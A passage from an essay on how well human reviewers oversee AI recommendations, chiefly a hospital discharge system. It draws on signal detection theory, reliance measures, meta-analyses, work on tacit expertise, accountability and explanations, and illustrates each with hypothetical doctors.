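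Psychologists analyse tasks like this with *signal detection theory*. Gaube and colleagues apply it to human oversight. The overseer looks for cues that something is wrong and may miss them through inattention, low motivation or lack of training. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which tests language models as overseers, defines a *hit* as rejecting a wrong recommendation and a *false alarm* as rejecting a right one. In these terms, *d* is the hit rate and *f* is the false-alarm rate.

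In the theory, both rates depend on the reviewer's *sensitivity* and her *criterion*. Sensitivity, written *d′* (distinct from the rate *d*), measures how well she can tell wrong recommendations from right ones. The criterion is how much evidence she requires before she rejects a recommendation. If she becomes more suspicious without learning anything new, her criterion falls and both *d* and *f* rise. Walking the patient down the corridor increases her sensitivity, so *d* can rise without *f* rising.

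In the standard model, the evidence of a problem varies from case to case along two bell curves of equal width, one for right recommendations and one for wrong ones. Sensitivity is the distance between their peaks in standard deviations. A reviewer who rejects half of wrong recommendations (*d* = 0.5) and 5% of right ones (*f* = 0.05) has a sensitivity of about 1.6. She could do better with the same information by adjusting how much evidence she requires before rejecting to suit the system. If 90% of its recommendations are right (*p* = 0.9), she should require more evidence. She would then reject about 30% of wrong recommendations and 1.5% of right ones, which would raise accuracy from 90.5% to about 91.6%. At *p* = 0.99, she should accept almost everything. She would then catch about one wrong recommendation in 40, and accuracy would rise from 99% without her to roughly 99.01%.

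A reviewer who knows how accurate the system is can avoid making outcomes worse, but if the system is very accurate, she will hardly improve them unless the errors she catches are especially serious or she has much better information than the system does.

### Clinicians who caught more errors and did worse

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, derive a version of the veto condition for decisions with two possible answers. Their condition, which they call *Human Correction*, is that the AI must be wrong in more than half of the cases where the final decision sides with the human against it. This is equivalent to the condition above as long as nobody abandons an answer that the human and the AI agree on.

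They then examined seven clinical datasets in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and made a final decision. The published counts are detailed enough to calculate *d* and *f*.

| | Knee MRI | Colorectal endoscopy |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone right (*p*) | 80% | 73% |
| Clinicians alone right | 76% | 77% |
| Wrong AI answers rejected (*d*) | 66% | 42% |
| Right AI answers rejected (*f*) | 20% | 5.5% |
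| Final decision right | 77% | 80% |

The radiologists reading knee scans caught a much larger share of the AI's errors than the endoscopists did, yet they were less accurate than the AI alone because they corrected 203 wrong answers but changed 249 right answers to wrong ones. The endoscopists corrected 1,199 wrong answers and changed 424 right ones. Across all seven studies, *d* ranged from 29% to 86% and *f* from 5.5% to 20%, so the worked example's *f* of 5% is about as good as the best of these groups achieved.

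The final decisions were more accurate than both the clinicians alone and the AI alone in three of the seven studies. In the other four, the AI was better than the clinicians, and Human Correction failed. Most of the damage in those four studies came from clinicians who were wrong at first and kept their answer when the AI was right. Clinicians who were right at first and then saw a wrong AI answer kept their own answer about 85% to 91% of the time. These counts, reported by Campagner and colleagues, suggest a different explanation from the "dominance trap" they propose, in which a strong system discourages people from correcting it. Having to commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's may have made the clinicians more stubborn.

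### Measures of appropriate reliance

In 2023, Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures that show this pattern. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces the definitions, which require the person to answer once before seeing the AI's advice and once after.

- *Relative AI reliance*: of the cases in which the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, the share in which she ends up with the right answer.
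- *Relative self-reliance*: of the cases in which she was right at first and the AI was wrong, the share in which she keeps the right answer.

The radiologists had a relative self-reliance of 91% and a relative AI reliance of only 16%, compared with 64% and 77% for the endoscopists. A test that measured only resistance to bad advice would have ranked the radiologists higher.

Both measures leave out the cases in which the person and the AI agreed from the start. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, explain that this is an advantage over simply counting how often people accept wrong advice and reject right advice, because a simple count cannot distinguish someone who recognised good advice from someone who already had the same idea. The drawback is that the two measures do not show how often the reviewer knows something the AI doesn't, which also affects accuracy.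 In one of the other endoscopy studies, on ulcerative colitis, clinicians switched to the AI's right answer in only a third of the cases where they had been wrong, yet the final decisions were more accurate than those of either the AI or the clinicians alone. The clinicians had often been right where the AI was wrong, and they mostly kept their answers in those cases.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) compares a reviewer's results with the best possible combination of her own predictions and the AI's. If that combination barely improves on the AI alone, she has little to add, and teaching her when to trust the AI will not help much. If it is far better than her actual results, she has useful information that she is not using well.

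These measures are hard to use outside the laboratory. Raees and Papangelis found 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance objectively, and 20 of them had people decide before seeing the AI's advice. On a hospital ward, the doctor sees the recommendation first, so the hospital has no initial answer to compare with her decision. Of the 22 studies, 20 used novices and seven used a simulated AI system.

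### What experiments find on average

When an AI system is better at a task than the people using it, letting them make the final decision usually lowers accuracy. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems they studied, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. They expressed each result as a difference in standard deviations to combine studies that used different scales.

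People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The combination beat people alone by 0.46 when the people were better than the AI, but did 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. A hospital that measures only whether doctors improve with the system will therefore tend to report a success, even if the system would have done better without the doctors.

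Vaccaro and colleagues use two tasks from a single research project to illustrate how much depends on the reviewer. The AI was right 73% of the time in both. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with AI. People classifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with AI. Because the AI's accuracy, *p*, was the same, the veto condition was equally demanding in both tasks, so only the reviewers' ability to tell good advice from bad can explain the difference. To get from 73% to 90%, the people classifying birds must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's mistakes, even if they never changed a right answer to a wrong one. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust their own opinion.

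The same team has since built *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a meta-analysis that AI agents keep up to date. Its October 2026 version covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, all on generative AI and almost none in the earlier analysis. The pattern is similar. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations but fell 0.35 short of the better of people alone and AI alone. Only 171 of the results allow the second comparison, and excluding the outlying experiments reduces the shortfall to 0.20. The analysis also covers writing and other creative work, in which nobody accepts or rejects a recommendation, so it is less direct evidence about vetoes than the 2024 figures.

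Both averages may understate what trained reviewers can do. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyses the 74 papers behind the 2024 figures and finds that few of the experiments gave participants much chance to learn, for example by telling them whether their decisions had been right. Results were somewhat better in studies that gave such feedback, though the evidence is tentative and the studies differed in other ways. In practice, feedback is uneven. Ward staff, for example, learn which patients come back after discharge, but not which ones they could safely have sent home a day earlier.

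### An experiment on human monitors

The meta-analyses do not show whether people intervene in the right places. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, tested this with 292 participants, mostly students at ETH Zurich. Participants read short profiles of American high-school students, with details such as favourite subject and family background, and predicted each student's rank in a maths test on a scale from 0 to 100. For each block of five profiles, they chose to get estimates from either a statistical model or another person. The researchers had selected human estimates that were almost identical to the model's. One group had to submit the estimates unchanged, while the other could adjust them first.

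Participants who could adjust the estimates were off by 18.0 points on average, against 17.4 for those who could not. The difference is small, but the adjustments were supposed to improve accuracy. Participants adjusted 63% of the estimates, and they chose which ones to adjust less well than if they had picked at random. They adjusted 64% of the more accurate estimates but only 60% of the worst quarter, and they changed the worst ones by less (9.6 points against 11.3).

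Clumsiness probably explains only part of the result. The monitors saw the same profile that the model had used. The model's largest errors presumably concerned students who did much better or worse than their profile suggested, and the monitors could not have identified those students from the screen. A teacher who knew the students, or an expert, might have done better. The experiment is therefore good evidence about monitors who have only the information the system has, like Dr Chan with her screen, and weaker evidence about Dr Abel.

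In a summary for an Oxford law blog, Sele and Chugunova write that people were less likely to adjust the model's estimates than the human ones. But the paper reports that people adjusted both equally often and made smaller changes to the model's. The finding about large errors held for both the model's estimates and the human ones.

The option to adjust the model's estimates clearly made the model more popular. Participants chose it over the human source 66% of the time when they could not change its estimates and 73% of the time when they could. They were also more confident in their predictions when they had this option. An organisation may therefore add a human reviewer to win acceptance for a system and lose accuracy as a result.

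### How much of the decision is the reviewer's

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, measure how much a person contributes to the decisions she makes with a system's help. Their measure uses *entropy*, which is the uncertainty about an outcome in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a foregone conclusion has none. If *X* is the person's action and *Y* the system's output, her share of responsibility is

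Resp(*X*) = *H*(*X*|*Y*) / *H*(*X*).

*H*(*X*) is the uncertainty about what she will do, and *H*(*X*|*Y*) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the system's output. Her share is 0 if she always follows the system, since no uncertainty remains, and 1 if her actions are independent of its output.

Suppose the discharge system recommends discharge for half the patients and a longer stay for the others, and is right 90% of the time in both groups. One doctor rejects exactly the 10% of recommendations that are wrong, so all her decisions are right. A second doctor rejects 10% at random and is right 82% of the time. Both have a share of 47%, because an observer who knows the recommendation still has 0.47 bits of uncertainty, out of one, about either doctor's decision. A doctor who tossed a coin for every patient would have a share of 100%. The formula doesn't take into account which decisions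 are right, so it measures only how much the doctor contributes to them.

In Douer and Meyer's first experiment, 60 students played factory inspectors. They judged whether an item was defective from the length of a rectangle, with help from a system that showed a red or green light. The researchers set each participant's own sensitivity at 1 or 2.3 by controlling how much the lengths of good and defective items overlapped. Each participant worked with two systems, one with a sensitivity of 1 and one with a sensitivity of 2.3. Participants with a sensitivity of 1 should have left nearly everything to the stronger system, contributing only 12% themselves. They contributed 46%, and their combined sensitivity was 2.0, below the 2.3 they would have achieved by always following the light.

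A high share is sometimes best, though. In Douer and Meyer's model, the ideal share for an equally weak inspector and an equally strong system is 73% if the designers have set the system to avoid missing defects so strictly that it also flags 65% of the good items. Even an inspector with poor eyesight should then overrule many of the alarms, because the system weights missed defects and false alarms very differently from the way the factory does.

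### When there is no right answer

In a judgment call, *p*, *d* and *f* are undefined. Raees and Papangelis point out that researchers have developed reliance measures mostly for tasks with a fixed right answer, and that other tasks may need different ones. Such measures are needed because people do take advice on judgment calls. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), which concerns personal and moral advice, cites research in which AI advice influenced people's moral judgments even when the advice was inconsistent.

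Douer and Meyer's measure needs no answer key and would still work, but it counts everything the system's output does not predict, including whim, as the reviewer's share. In the Anthropic trial, analysts chose the agent's side 86% of the time. If they chose each option equally often overall, their share would be 58%, which looks respectable but could include whim.

A more direct test is how much the agent's preferred option influences reviewers. Researchers can measure this by assigning that preference at random, as the Anthropic trial did. The ideal amount of influence may be above zero, since some of it may come from good arguments.

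A hospital could also test whether a doctor's decisions are consistent. It could give her pairs of invented patients who differ only in ways that should not matter, such as their names and the order of the notes, and count how often she treats both alike. The two patients in each pair should come with opposite recommendations. Otherwise, a doctor who accepts every recommendation would look consistent only because the system was. Even then, a high score is not enough, because a doctor who never discharges anyone would get a perfect score.

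Finally, a reviewer can say what would change their decision, and someone can check whether it does. Dr Abel might say that he would keep the patient in if her oxygen fell below a certain level when she walked. A few weeks later, he gets a similar invented case in which the patient's oxygen falls below that level. If he discharges that patient, he was not going by the condition he stated. Peh and colleagues propose measuring people's own understanding with the AI switched off. That makes sense here too, because an AI assistant could easily supply a plausible condition.

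The test works less well for Dr Dunn. She knows her medicine, so she would name the oxygen level too, and she would probably keep the patient in if it fell. To find out that she also discharges people when the ward is short of beds, the tester would have to think of varying the number of beds.

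## Whether a decision needs a reason its maker can state

A doctor can improve outcomes by rejecting AI recommendations even when she cannot explain why, provided her unease comes far more often with wrong recommendations than with right ones. Some philosophers think a proven record justifies a decision even if nobody can say why the method works. Others hold that the person who decides must be able to answer for the decision, or that the patient is owed a reason however the doctor reached it.

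### A good record as a ground

Doctors have prescribed lithium as a mood stabiliser for decades, although nobody can fully explain why it works. Berman Chan (2023), in *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, responds to an argument that the philosopher Alex John London bases on such cases. If doctors may prescribe a drug nobody understands because trials show that it helps, it seems they may also follow an AI system nobody understands. Doctors also have reason to distrust plausible explanations. Surgeons long performed radical mastectomies on the theory that removing more tissue would keep breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials refuted the theory.

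Some writers have called the preference for AI systems that doctors can follow a "lethal prejudice", because they think choosing these over more accurate systems leads to deaths. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) reply in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* that clinicians may prefer a system they can interpret to a more accurate one they cannot. The more accurate system may then save nobody, because clinicians will not use it. But clinicians' preferences may vary. *I don’t think people are ready to trust these algorithms* reports interviews about diagnosing rare diseases. One participant would trust an AI system after a good randomised trial, as with a new heart drug, but many others wanted to know how the system worked.

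In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) offer a theory for trusting computer simulations, which take too many steps for any person to check. They start from the philosopher Alvin Goldman's *process reliabilism*, which holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. *Computational reliabilism* applies this to simulations. Someone who believes a result because a reliable simulation produced it is justified, even if she cannot follow the computation.

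By the standard of plain process reliabilism, Dr Bell's belief that the patient can go home is justified as long as the discharge system is in fact reliable, even if he has no idea whether it is. Durán and Formanek ask for more, because they want anyone who calls a method reliable to be able to say why. They list four sources of such reasons:

- tests that the program correctly implements its model and that its results match the world;
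- agreement between models built in different ways;
- a history of successes and failures;
- expert knowledge, which they consider weak on its own.

A track record is therefore only part of the case for a system. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the theory to machine learning and discusses a network that two computer scientists trained to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. They used more than 1,850 identity photographs and reported accuracy of about 95%. When they assigned the labels at random, accuracy fell to 48%, so the network had presumably found some real difference between the two sets of pictures. Durán argues that this result still doesn't justify believing that a man is a criminal because of his face.

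A discharge system could also have a misleadingly good record. If the hospital counts every patient who does not come back within 30 days as a success, the successes will include patients who died at home or went to another hospital.

Suppose the record is sound, and the system is right for 95% of patients like this one. Dr Bell could cite that figure as a reason to accept the recommendation if he knew that the patient belonged to the group on which the hospital tested the system. But a good record equally justifies following the recommendation without a reviewer.

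### A doubt about one patient

A reviewer is there to catch the cases in which a reliable system is wrong, and a record of past success gives her little help with that. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, discuss measures of whether a person and an AI system do better together than either does alone. Researchers can calculate these measures only once they know the right answers, so a doctor cannot use them to decide whether to rely on the AI in a current case. Ferrario and colleagues treat past success as evidence that the whole procedure, including the doctor's part in it, is reliable. That may help a patient or a regulator decide whether to trust the procedure, but it doesn't help Dr Abel decide what to do when he sees the patient's oxygen fall.

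Some philosophers would say the doctor should set aside what he saw. According to *preemptionism*, a recognised authority's verdict should replace a person's own reasons rather than add to them. Preemptionists argue that if the system is right more often than the doctor, mixing in his own opinion will lower accuracy. In Sele and Chugunova's experiment, participants made slightly worse predictions when they could adjust the estimates they received, which fits this argument well.

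Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, rejects preemptionism for AI systems, partly because users may wrongly assume that a successful system has already considered everything they know. Lange would have them treat its output as a weighty reason among others. They should defer by default, but withhold or reconsider their deference in any of four situations:

- the question lies outside the area in which the system has proved itself;
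- there is evidence of bias or recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable person or system disagrees;
- the user has evidence that the system plausibly did not consider.

Dr Abel's walk down the corridor falls under the last of these, and a calculation shows how much it should count. With the system's record of 95%, the odds that discharge is right start at 19 to 1. Suppose that, among patients the system recommends for discharge, a sharp fall in oxygen is 40 times as common in those who should stay as in those who can leave. Once the walk reveals such a fall, the odds become 19 to 40, and the probability that discharge is right drops from 95% to about 32%. Dr Abel needs both the record and the walk to reach this figure.

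A reviewer who wants to reject a recommendation can nearly always think of something the system might have missed. But Dr Abel can be sure that his evidence is new to the system, because the patient's record contains no measurement taken while she was walking. To be sure of this, he needs to know what information the system receives, but not how it uses it. Dr Bell's unease fits none of Lange's four situations unless it reflects evidence about the patient that he has noticed but cannot name.

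### Skill that is hard to put into words

Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, people can pick out a familiar face among a thousand but usually cannot say how they recognise it.

The psychologist Gary Klein found a similar kind of knowledge among fire commanders. He had expected them to compare at least two options, but they usually considered only one. They recognised a familiar type of situation, thought of an action that suited it, imagined how it would play out and went ahead if they saw no problem. Klein called this *recognition-primed decision making*. In *Sources of Power* (1998), he describes a lieutenant who ordered his crew out of a burning house without knowing why, shortly before the floor collapsed. The lieutenant thought he was fighting a kitchen fire, but the main fire was in the basement. At first he credited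 extrasensory perception, and only later did he work out that the living room had been too hot and too quiet for a kitchen fire. If he had needed to state a reason before ordering his crew out, he would have given the order too late.

Daniel Kahneman, known for his research on the errors of intuition, wrote *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) with Gary Klein to find out where they disagreed. They agreed that an intuition deserves trust if the environment is regular enough to provide reliable cues to what will happen and the person has learned those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. They also agreed that a person's confidence in an intuition is poor evidence that it is right.

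An experienced ward doctor may well meet both conditions when she judges whether a patient is getting worse, since she has seen many such patients and often learns within a day or two whether she was right. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in neonatal intensive care who could detect dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive.

A doctor who is an expert on pneumonia can still be a novice at spotting the system's mistakes, because that is a different skill and most reviewers have little chance to learn it. Dr Bell sees 30 recommendations a morning, and at 95% accuracy only one or two of them are wrong. If he sends a patient home too early, she may come back a week later and see a different doctor. When the supplier updates the system, new errors may replace the old ones.

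The source of Dr Bell's unease therefore matters. If he passed the patient's bed this morning and something about her breathing bothered him, the feeling may draw on years of experience with patients. If he has seen only the screen, he probably has no information that the system lacks.

The neonatal nurses could not at first explain how they recognised an infection. Researchers then took them through particular cases and identified the cues they used, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature. Someone who cannot give a reason now may be able to give one later, with help. Until then, unease is a better reason for examining a patient than for deciding what to do with her. If Dr Bell spends ten minutes walking her down the corridor, he will either find a reason to reject the recommendation or have less reason to doubt it. A third button on the discharge screen, labelled "examine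 first", would help him do this.

### Answering for the decision

Even a doctor whose hunches are usually right may have to account for one that was wrong. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set out two conditions for such control, partly in response to the debate about autonomous weapons. Under the *tracking* condition, a system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of the situation. Under the *tracing* condition, people must be able to trace an outcome to at least one person involved in designing or operating the system who understands what it can do and knows that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

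If the system includes the doctor who reviews its output, tracking fails with Dr Bell and Dr Chan, who would have sent the patient home even if walking had lowered her oxygen. With Dr Dunn, the outcome does respond to a reason, but the reason is the shortage of beds. Tracing requires less of the reviewing doctor, because the responsible person could be a senior physician who introduced the system and knows its weaknesses. Jonker, Cavalcante Siebert and Murukannaiah (2023) point out in *Reflective Hybrid Intelligence for Meaningful Human Control in Decision-Support Systems* that a system that adapts without human involvement could undermine tracing, since the relevant people would probably lose their moral understanding of what it does.

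In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) expect more of the person who decides. They distinguish between *weak* automation bias, where someone follows a system without consulting easily available contrary evidence, and *strong* automation bias, where someone follows it despite having seen such evidence. They consider the weak form a kind of negligence.

To illustrate the strong form, Jovchevski and colleagues imagine a radiologist whose system classifies a lung nodule as benign. He notices the nodule's irregular, spiky edges and knows that the patient has smoked heavily, both well-known warning signs, but he discharges the patient without follow-up because he believes the system is more likely to be right. This is *epistemic deference*, treating another's judgment as more credible than one's own simply because of whose judgment it is. If asked to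 justify the decision, he can say only that the system has generally been reliable. Jovchevski and colleagues find this insufficient when a person's fundamental interests are at stake, because the radiologist is there to weigh the recommendation against the facts of the case. They consider an error that results from such deference more troubling than the same error by a fully automated system to which people had openly handed the decision.

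There is evidence that people follow AI advice against their own judgment. In one experiment that Jovchevski and colleagues cite, participants in a trust game who thought their partner very unlikely to cooperate still cooperated 44% of the time when an AI system advised them to, compared with 6% in the control group. Advice from a human expert had no significant effect.

It is harder to say when deference is a mistake. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that it can be rational if the system reliably outperforms people on a task they cannot check. In another experiment they cite, 28 pathology experts used AI to help them make 560 estimates of the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. They gave up their own estimate for the AI's in 67 cases, which improved the result in 29 and worsened it in 38. Jovchevski and colleagues count only the 38 as automation bias, but the experts did the same thing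 in all 67 cases and could not have known at the time which changes would help. The radiologist's case is clearer because he had specific grounds for doubt and could have ordered another scan, but did nothing about his doubts.

*I'm afraid I can't let you do that, Doctor* (Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel, 2022) considers what a doctor owes when she rejects a diagnostic system's diagnosis. Some conflicts between the two come from a plain error, as when the doctor miscopies a patient's treatment history or the system misreads an image. In others, nobody can identify a mistake on either side, as might happen when the system finds early breast cancer and the doctor finds none. Kempt and colleagues call such a disagreement *meaningful* only if the doctor can understand how the system arrived at its diagnosis.

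In their view, the doctor should make the final decision, and even has a "prerogative to be wrong", because the system cannot take responsibility. But she must have reasons for rejecting a reasonable diagnosis, just as she would for rejecting a colleague's second opinion, and being willing to take responsibility is not a substitute for having reasons. By this standard, Dr Bell may not reject a recommendation on unease alone.

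Kempt and colleagues also suggest that a doctor deserves less blame for a wrong diagnosis if the system agreed with her. Doctors who need a reason only for rejecting a recommendation already have an incentive to accept it, and reducing the blame adds to that incentive. Kempt and colleagues worry that doctors will wait for the system's diagnosis and adjust their own to match. The incentive exists outside medicine too. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey in which Canadian judges and lawyers preferred to use risk-assessment tools because the tools made their decisions less risky for them personally, even though many did not think the tools particularly reliable. A hospital could reduce the imbalance by expecting doctors to justify accepting a recommendation as fully as rejecting one.

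But requiring reasons can also make the reviewer easier to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), describes how people can take the blame for the failure of an automated system over which they had little control. The term *moral crumple zone* comes from the part of a car that protects the driver in a crash, but here the technology is protected at the expense of the nearest human operator. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, for which the operators received much of the blame. A valve was stuck open, but a light on their control panel suggested it was closed because the light showed only the command sent to the valve, not its position.

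If Dr Chan's patient collapses at home, investigators will find her signed note, which reads "no fever, oxygen normal". The note makes it look as though Dr Chan weighed the evidence and made the decision herself. If the hospital had given her no time to open the chart, the note would mainly protect the hospital. Demanding reasons from reviewers is reasonable only if they have the time and information to find them, and the power to act on them.

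### What the patient is owed

In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) objects that researchers studying human oversight usually examine whether the professional using the AI system, such as a judge, doctor or recruiter, still exercises sound judgment. They pay too little attention to whether the person affected can understand, question and reshape the decision. Ji takes the term *opting* from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, who used it for facing a life-changing and often irreversible choice as one's own. People can instead drift into a future through inertia or procedure. Under the *illusion of opting*, they appear to make a meaningful choice, but an AI system has already shaped which futures seem realistic or desirable to them.

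Going home after pneumonia is rarely a choice of that kind, but the objection still applies to the discharge case. The system counted living alone against discharge, but the patient knew that her niece had moved in. Dr Abel found this out, while Dr Chan relied on the screen and never asked her. Berman Chan raises a related concern that, even when opaque systems give reliable results, doctors who cannot explain decisions to patients provide less effective and less respectful care. Berman Chan would therefore limit such systems to patients in dire straits and cases where the doctor can confirm the result independently.

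Ji asks for room to question decisions rather than for stated reasons, but it is hard to question a decision without knowing the reasons for it. If the reasons are given for the patient's benefit, a nurse could explain them just as well as the doctor who made the decision.

The stated grounds do have to be ones on which the decision depends. Otherwise the patient gains nothing by refuting them. Dr Dunn, for example, would still need the bed. The hospital could solve this problem without investigating her motives by letting the patient appeal to a second doctor who has no responsibility for beds and would decide only on the stated grounds. A later section covers whether the law gives patients a right to an explanation.

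### Recommendations that turn on values

Suppose the system recommends that the woman move to a nursing home. The recommendation depends partly on facts, such as how likely she is to fall at home, and a good track record can support the system's estimate of that risk. It also depends on how much she values safety compared with living in her own flat. A track record cannot show that the system weighs these correctly, because there are no known correct answers to check it against. Doctors cannot develop a reliable intuition for this weighing for the same reason. Someone therefore has to state the reasons for the move, so that the woman can say whether they matter to her.

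Two people can agree on a decision for different reasons. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* reports an experiment in which 121 people completed a questionnaire about their values and read eight everyday dilemmas. One dilemma was whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or prepare for a presentation at work. Three AI advisers responded to each dilemma, and participants picked the one they would want to ask about a similar decision. The table shows the advice for someone whose questionnaire ranked caring for others above achievement, and how often participants chose each type of adviser across all eight dilemmas.

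| Recommendation | Reason | Chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the party | Being there shows that you care about your friend | 31% |
| Go to the party | It strengthens your reputation | 29% |
| Stay home and prepare | Caring for a friend includes not overextending yourself | 40% |

The researchers suggest that people may like to hear the case for an alternative when it appeals to values they hold. But they inferred each participant's preferred option from the questionnaire instead of asking. Someone who cares deeply about friends may still have wanted to stay home, and only one adviser recommended that. When two advisers recommended the same option, their reasons made no detectable difference to how often participants chose each adviser. A fourth adviser, who recommended staying home for the sake of achievement, would have helped to separate the appeal of the reason from the appeal of the recommendation.

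Participants then considered using the same advisers for new tasks, such as replying to a hostile comment or screening job applicants. They no longer preferred the adviser who shared their values but recommended the other option. They declined to use any adviser in 12% of cases where it would only give advice, and in 38% of cases where it would act on their behalf. It makes sense to be more cautious about letting an adviser act, because a person can still reject advice.

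In the nursing home case, a difference in reasons might matter only later. The system may recommend the move because it reduces hospital readmissions, while the woman agrees because two of her friends live there. If the friends leave, she loses her reason for staying, but the system's recommendation does not change. If her file records only her consent, a doctor reading it will not know to ask her again.

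## What explaining the recommendation achieves

When a reviewer has no reason for her choice, the obvious remedy is to have the AI system give her one by explaining its recommendation. Most experiments have found that explanations make reviewers more willing to accept whatever the system recommends, with little sign that they help reviewers notice when a particular recommendation is wrong. Accepting more recommendations improves a reviewer's results if the system is better than she is, but it leaves the system's errors in place.

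### What each kind of explanation lets a reviewer check

*Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Ma, 2024), a survey of user studies, distinguishes global explanations, which describe how a system works overall, from local ones, which explain a single output. A doctor deciding about one patient mostly sees local explanations. The common kinds might look like this on the discharge screen:

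| Kind | What the screen shows | What the doctor can check | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature importance | "No fever: +13 points. Lives alone: −6 points." | Whether the patient has no fever and lives alone | Whether the weights are right, and what the system never considered |
| Similar past cases | Three pneumonia patients who went home on day four and recovered | Whether those patients resemble hers | How many similar patients came back |
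| Confidence figure | "94% likely to be safe" | Nothing about this patient | Whether she is one of the other 6% |
| Written rationale | "No fever for 48 hours and stable oxygen, so she can recover at home." | Each claim, against the chart | Whether the claims are enough, and whether they produced the recommendation |

The weights in a *feature importance* explanation depend on the method used to calculate them, although they look like measurements. One method removes a factor and records how much the output changes. If the system's estimate that discharge is safe falls from 94% to 81% without the temperature readings, those readings get 13 points. This method misleads when factors overlap. Suppose the estimate is 60% with neither of two readings and 90% with either or both. Removing one reading leaves the estimate at 90%, so each gets 0 points. *Shapley values*, which average a factor's contribution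 over every order in which the factors could be added, give each reading 15 points. Both calculations are done correctly, but they would give a doctor quite different ideas of what mattered.

*Similar past cases* have a different weakness because, according to Ma, systems generally look for training examples with the same label as the current case. If the label is "safe to discharge", the screen will show patients who did well at home but not equally similar patients who did badly, because those patients carry the other label.

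A confidence figure doesn't explain why the system made its recommendation, as Ma acknowledges, but it can help a reviewer decide which recommendations to examine. This requires the figures to be *calibrated*, meaning that about 94% of the recommendations marked 94% turn out to be right. Only someone who follows up many patients can establish that they are calibrated.

The *written rationale* is the most natural to read, and language models can produce one for almost any recommendation. (*Contrastive explanations*, which address why the system did not recommend something else, come up in a later section.)

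### More acceptance of right and wrong advice alike

*Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) reports the classic experiment. People did tasks such as answering law-school admission questions and judging whether a review was positive, with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. The system's help improved their accuracy, but adding explanations did not improve it further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the system's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

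Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, found much the same with a modern language model. Their 240 participants had all bought or evaluated used cars. Each participant judged whether the asking prices in 16 real listings, which included photographs and specifications, were reasonable or too high. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 advised them, and the researchers chose the listings so that its advice was right 75% of the time. Half of the participants also read a short explanation of the advice.

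Explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. Rejection of wrong advice fell from 40.0% to 37.7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Because most of the advice was correct, the share of correct decisions rose from about 62% to 65%.

These rates correspond to a sensitivity (*d′*) of about 0.27 without explanations and 0.35 with them, where 0 means guesswork. Mishra and colleagues found no evidence that explanations affected the two kinds of advice differently. Accuracy rose because participants more often followed a source that was more accurate than they were. Accepting every piece of advice would have taken less effort and given them 75% accuracy, compared with 66.9% for the best group. If the participants had been better judges of car prices than the AI, the same shift towards acceptance could have lowered their accuracy.

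The experiment also tested a more detailed disclosure, in which some participants saw the model's separate assessments of the photographs and the specifications next to its overall advice. When the two assessments agreed, showing them raised the acceptance of right advice from 70.8% to 80.0%, but it also cut the rejection of wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. When they disagreed, showing them had almost no effect. Participants seem to have treated agreement as a second opinion, although both assessments came from the same model and the researchers had arranged the listings so that the overall advice was no more accurate when they agreed. Disagreement may well be a warning sign in ordinary use, but these participants had no feedback from which to learn that.

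Making explanations less persuasive would probably not turn them into a useful check on a recommendation. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) tested this in a large experiment that varied how persuasive a language model's explanations were. Persuasiveness made no meaningful difference to accuracy, and no version did meaningfully better than showing the prediction alone. In exploratory analyses, though, the more persuasive explanations may have made it harder to tell right predictions from wrong ones.

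An explanation can draw attention away from the case. Mishra and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who could see how a model reached its predictions were less likely to notice its large errors, apparently because they were studying the model's reasoning. A doctor who spends all of her 90 seconds studying the bar chart of factors on the screen has no time to consider the patient.

### Whether the explanation makes checking cheaper

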